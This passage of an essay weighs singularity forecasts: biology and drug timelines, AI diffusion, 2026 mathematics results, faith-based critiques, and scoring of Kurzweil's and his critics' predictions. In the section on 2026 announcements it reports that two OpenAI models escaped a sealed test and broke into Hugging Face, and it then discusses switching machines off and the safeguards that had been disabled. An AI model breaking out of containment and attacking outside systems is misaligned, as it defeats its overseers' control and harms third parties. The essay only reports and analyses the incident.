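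But he rejects the view that intelligence would add little. He expects AI to make biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could do a century's work in one year, but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. This makes sense if the obstacle is a delay rather than a limit on the overall rate. Some experiments must be done in sequence, but many projects can go through those stages at the same time.

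His evidence for the tenfold figure is that perhaps half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. This is reasonable evidence that more talent would help, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten. Repeated success can also come from a well-equipped laboratory, and most discoveries look overdue in hindsight. The fall in medical research productivity suggests that ten times as much talent would bring less than ten times as many discoveries.

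Amodei is more convincing about clinical trials. They are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a large trial. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to 1/d², where *d* is the size of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. He argues that regulators could have approved the covid vaccines in about two months, which implies that people and their rules caused most of the delay in approving them.

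Amodei's suggestion that lifespans might double to 150 in the same period is weaker. Nobody could confirm that within ten years by watching people age. He hopes for biomarkers, measurements that show early on how fast somebody is ageing. But researchers can't know that a biomarker predicts lifespan until they have compared it with how long people actually lived.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly above the best humans for those five to ten years. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably improve itself, but with diminishing returns. The objection has some force because a much smarter mind might need far fewer rounds of experiment, even though more speed would make little difference.

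### From discovery to use

Even a finished discovery has to reach the people who would use it. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will spread slowly, like electricity and other general-purpose technologies. Their newsletter of the same name divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast, so the effects on society would be gradual even if AI kept improving rapidly.

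Some of these limits are a form of Kelly's objection. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes two of them in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. A self-driving car has to encounter failures on real roads before it can learn from them, which takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. They add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A badly placed menu option had held use back, and a software update removed much of that barrier.

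Medicine is a better example for the critics. According to Prospect, Geoffrey Hinton said nine years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a slow start doesn't show that a technology is like earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though they don't think this would lead to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory before the public had adopted the technology.

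### Mathematics, medicine and software in 2026

Mathematics should be the best field for thinkism, because a proof needs no laboratory. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reported the company's claim that 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro.

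Checking the results is much slower. If a mathematician spent a forty-hour week on each manuscript, checking them all would take about 14 years. OpenAI has translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But Lean checks only what the code states, so someone still has to confirm that the code matches the paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two didn't match for Navier–Stokes. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution and the paper contains something different. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

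The other claims are less certain. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted that mathematicians still had to assess the October manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said mathematicians should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until other people could use the model to replicate the results. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. Many physicists have little need of the proof because the theory's predictions already match experiments.

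These results show that Kelly's objection doesn't apply to mathematics, though his examples all came from natural science. They also show that when thinking is fast, people can be the slowest part of the work, even with no experiment to wait for.

Biology fits his argument much better. Suppose a laboratory studies a group of enzymes for several years and shares its findings with an AI, which then works out what the enzymes do. The AI would have contributed something important, but the discovery would still depend on the laboratory's years of work.

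Much of the slow work in developing a drug comes after it has been designed. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung-scarring disease and design a drug for it, rentosertib, in about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, the company published the results of a twelve-week trial with 71 patients. The results were encouraging, but the trial was too small to establish whether the drug works.

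Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug helps patients. This is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small. So far, AI seems to have been better at designing safe molecules than at working out what causes a disease.

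Even in software, which needs no cells or patients, AI coding tools have raised coding activity much more than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and found that tools which complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. According to MIT Sloan, developers with these tools started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

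The researchers blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value of zero would mean that they are like left and right shoes, where extra lefts are useless. In the standard formula, with equal weight on AI effort A and human effort H, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

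If A and human effort both start at 1 and only A changes, doubling A raises output by 21 per cent, and making it infinite raises output by only 26 per cent.

That ceiling is less permanent than the ones in biology, where a machine that replaced every researcher in a drug trial would still have to wait for the patients' lungs to respond to the drug. Machines might also take over the slow steps in software, such as reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to build, and then the 0.25 would no longer apply. But better programmers, human or not, can't raise the usage figures much, because people have only so many hours a day to spend on apps.

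## Whether the belief rests on faith, and how the forecasts turned out

Some critics think the case for a singularity is so weak that something other than evidence must sustain the belief, and they usually suggest religion. Fisher and Severini cite six works that accuse Kurzweil of religious argument. They also report that in a documentary about his life, he answered the question of whether God exists with "Not yet".

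### Heaven, resurrection and new bodies

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most careful comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers felt alienated in this world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in Moravec and Kurzweil. For them, the body makes people slow to learn and certain to die, cyberspace is the new world, and uploading provides the new body. They also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them.

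Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, doesn't claim that this makes the predictions false. He thinks they matter "whether or not they are plausible", because popular books influence what the public accepts and what governments fund. He also notes that in Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Religion affected how people received robots there too, but it didn't promise escape from the body.

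He goes a little further in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he says the parallels cast doubt on the predictions because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he adds that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to real technical achievements. How much the failed prophecies count therefore depends on whether the singularity should be classed with the Second Coming or with forecasts such as Moore's law, and the parallels aren't enough to settle that.

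Selmer Bringsjord is also the critic Chalmers answered over Gödel's theorem. In 2012, he and two co-authors argued that belief in the singularity rests on faith, whether or not the singularity ever comes. They looked for a sound argument for the singularity, either from pure reason or from observation, and found none. They compared it with the miracles of Christian doctrine, because both are momentous, unseen and remote in time.

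They argue in part that Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, isn't certain. This is true, but a belief can be uncertain without being religious, as a farmer's expectation of next year's harvest is. Vinge replied that pure reason is of little use outside mathematics, and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind entrepreneurs having a little faith, since without it the world would have fewer failures but would also lose many inventions.

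Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher trained in biology, called Kurzweil a crank in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (2011) and objected to phrases such as "progressive awakening" and "the universe wakes up". He also asked why, if intelligence is destined to fill the universe, this hasn't already happened somewhere else. That is a reasonable objection to Kurzweil's cosmic predictions, but it doesn't count against smarter machines on Earth. Several readers told him he had picked the easiest target and ignored the intelligence explosion.

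Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, extends the charge to the technology industry in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that its billionaires offer salvation through technology, including escape from death. In his view, this idea suits them because it turns social problems into technical ones and justifies the endless growth of their companies. That may well explain why the idea attracts so much money, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are false, since companies can also profit from true ones.

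### What a motive can show

A motive for believing something doesn't show that it is false. People longed to fly for thousands of years, and many who promised flying machines were cranks, but inventors eventually built aeroplanes that worked. Winfield divides believers into those who hope a benevolent machine will make them immortal and those who fear a machine will end civilisation. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for the second group, although religious visions of the apocalypse have always included doom too.

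The charge that the belief rests on faith is more useful as a reason to check how someone weighs evidence. If an argument has four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 41 per cent. Anyone who accepts those figures but is certain of the conclusion must be getting the rest of their confidence from something other than the argument.

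Another warning sign is a conclusion that stays the same when the reasons for it change. Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 even after he changed his view of how the software would be developed and computing fell behind his projections. This doesn't prove that he reasons backwards from the dates, because two errors can cancel out, but it is a good reason to ask what would change his mind. It is also fair to ask this of critics who find a new reason for doubt whenever a machine does something they had called impossible.

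### Do forecasters date the singularity just before their own deaths?

One version of the charge can be tested. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Nobody kept the data, but Kelly turned the idea into a "law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive at the last moment they could still benefit from them.

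Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on predictions of human-level AI. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave dates. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. In 55 cases, the researchers could estimate when the forecaster would die and compare that with the predicted date.

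Of the 55 predictions, 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About nine would have done so by chance if the gaps between predicted date and expected death had been spread evenly over sixty years. These results give the law almost no support.

AI Impacts used the same database to measure the correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI. If everybody expected AI on their eightieth birthday, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a 70-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. However, human-level AI wouldn't in itself save anyone from dying, so the law could still hold for uploading or the singularity, where Maes first noticed the pattern.

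Critics can accuse a forecaster of choosing a convenient date whatever date he gives, as Kurzweil's forecasts show. He will be 81 in 2029, close to an ordinary lifespan, so a critic can say that he hopes to be saved just in time. He would be 97 in 2045, and Pigliucci found that date convenient because Kurzweil would probably be dead before anyone could prove him wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern, in which forecasters always expect AI in about twenty years. Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough off that they may have retired before it arrives. About 36 per cent of the dated predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Examples include Good's guess of 1978, published in 1962, and Vinge's window, whose midpoint was 24 years away when he wrote.

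Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but this result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was justified, so the same person could appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again, 54 per cent of predictions by specialists in general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. The test of lifespans doesn't depend on the faulty column.

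### Kurzweil's 86 per cent

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019, among other years. He graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent. The programmer Dan Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that others, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, often repeat this figure.

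Independent reviewers were less impressed. In a *Forbes* review discussed in The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. One was "continued economic expansion", but the year began during the worst American recession since the 1930s. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong asked volunteers from the online forum LessWrong to rate the 2009 predictions on a five-step scale from true to false.

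He repeated the exercise for 2019. He divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 of the 46 volunteers sent in ratings, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* They judged 12 per cent of the predictions true and 52 per cent false.

| Raters and year | True | In between | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Volunteers, for 2009 | Just under a third | About a third | About a third |
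| Volunteers, for 2019 | 12% | 37% | 52% |

Much of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from their vague wording. He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He marked a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye correct because some existed.

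He is also generous about dates. He argued that because his predictions were for whole decades, one that came true a few years late was still essentially correct. If he applies the same rule to his 2029 prediction, a machine that reaches human level in 2032 might count as a success.

Even the number of predictions depends on how they are divided. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count by Kurzweil himself, in which 89 of 108 predictions were entirely correct. He had predicted in his book that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. If these are two predictions, Kurzweil got one of them right, but if they are a single forecast about intelligent roads, he was wrong.

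Splitting a prediction into several can also lower his score. Many of his failed predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller seems to be in the room. He was really wrong about one technology, but the error counted against him several times.

The volunteers weren't a random sample, and some may not have known about products that already existed. Nobody has rated another forecaster of the time in the same way, so it is hard to say whether a score of a third is good. Armstrong thought the 2009 results were pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead, and one reader noticed that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware and biology. That is mildly encouraging for his 2029 forecast, which depends on software. But his predictions in the same book for twice as far ahead did much worse, and his singularity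 forecast, published in 2005, was for forty years ahead.

### The announcements of 2026

If some heads of AI companies are right, the singularity has begun within Vinge's forecast window of 2005 to 2030. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and that Elon Musk later announced on X that it had arrived. On 25 July Sam Altman of OpenAI told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity".

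All three run companies that sell AI, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't refute them. Marcus's better objection, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, is that as far as he knows none of them has said what he means by "Singularity". Whether they are right depends on the definition.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual activity. Marcus had earlier listed ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage, and he judged that current AI could do no more than two. That was before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the number may have risen. But even a machine that beat every mathematician would not meet Good's definition if it was worse than an ordinary person at other intellectual work. Good's feedback loop may have started, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to produce runaway improvement.

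Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney attribute their definition to him, but it also requires the machine to improve itself. In Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), they argue that today's models can't do this because training fixes their weights before anyone uses them. Shortly before Altman spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter point out that the models were unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing from the break-in.

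This is a sound objection to the idea that a model wakes up and rewrites itself. It doesn't refute Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better successor and could do so with fixed weights. Riemer and Peter, like Kelly, also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks but is hopeless at others that any child can do. This unevenness is a good reason to doubt that superhuman intelligence in Vinge's sense has arrived.

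On the separate question of control, Marcus says that people can still switch the machines off, and that the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have happened if OpenAI had left its ordinary safeguards on. He is probably right that people can still switch them off. His point about the safeguards is less reassuring, because OpenAI had meant the sealed environment to be enough without them.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* defines the singularity as a rapid and irreversible transformation of human life. Pigliucci objected that by this definition there have already been several singularities, and Altman could reasonably claim to be living through another. But Kurzweil has also described the singularity as the time when people merge with AI through links to their brains and become much smarter, which nobody has done.

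The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, suggests that people might not notice the singularity when it happens, just as someone could cross the horizon of a large black hole without feeling anything. This comparison explains why people might announce the singularity too early or too late, but physicists can at least calculate where a black hole's horizon is. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of AI self-improvement so far, and compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

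By the demanding definitions, the singularity has not begun, and Hassabis's "foothills" claim is the easiest of the three to defend. Marcus also calls it the safer one. Vinge's forecast could still come true, because it runs until the end of 2030.

### How the critics have done

Critics should have to meet the same standard, although they start with an advantage. If each of ten breakthroughs has a 10 per cent chance of arriving this year, somebody who says "no" to all of them will be right about nine times out of ten without knowing anything about the subject. A fairer method is to ask for probabilities and score each one by its squared error,

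(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With one breakthrough in ten, the person who always says "no" averages 0.10, while someone who gives each a 10 per cent chance averages 0.09. Kurzweil and most of his critics rarely give probabilities, so nobody can score them this way.

Winfield denied that robots will be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049, and his forecast is still unresolved for all three dates. One of his reasons is that intelligence is hard to define, but this also makes his forecast hard to judge. If a program outperforms every scientist but no robot can look after a toddler, he and Kurzweil could both claim to have been right.

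He also argued that a machine built when he was writing might not have time to mature by 2029, since people need years of development to reach adult intelligence. That is a weak reason, because a machine can go through thousands of years of simulated practice in much less time. He compared the gap between narrow and general AI to the gap between today's spaceflight and faster-than-light travel. This comparison has also held up poorly, because a single model can now do a wide range of work that once needed separate programs, while nobody has made comparable progress towards faster-than-light travel.

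The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been more careful. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them publicly every year since. He expected no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Even with those dates, the wording leaves some room for dispute. Large language models took over the field at the start of that period, but they are a form of deep learning, so a strict judge could mark him wrong.

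Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known critic to have changed his mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong in 1997. He still scorned Kurzweil's ideas for years, but in a 2023 podcast interview he said that recent AI had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He had thought machines that rivalled people were probably centuries away, and now feared that they would soon surpass us.

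His change of mind suggests that he responds to evidence, since he found the conclusion terrifying and had nothing to gain from it. It doesn't show when such machines will arrive, and his fear could prove mistaken, as his earlier confidence did.

The main forecasts on both sides remain open:

| Forecast | Date that will test it |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil: machines match humans by 2029 | End of 2029 |
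| Marcus: no singularity this decade | End of the decade |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence by 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | 2045 |
| Brooks: no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048 | Start of 2048 |
| Winfield: no robots smarter than people | 2029, 2039 and 2049 |

One of the forecasts will be judged by rules that both sides accepted in advance. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 did well are too short to meet these rules.
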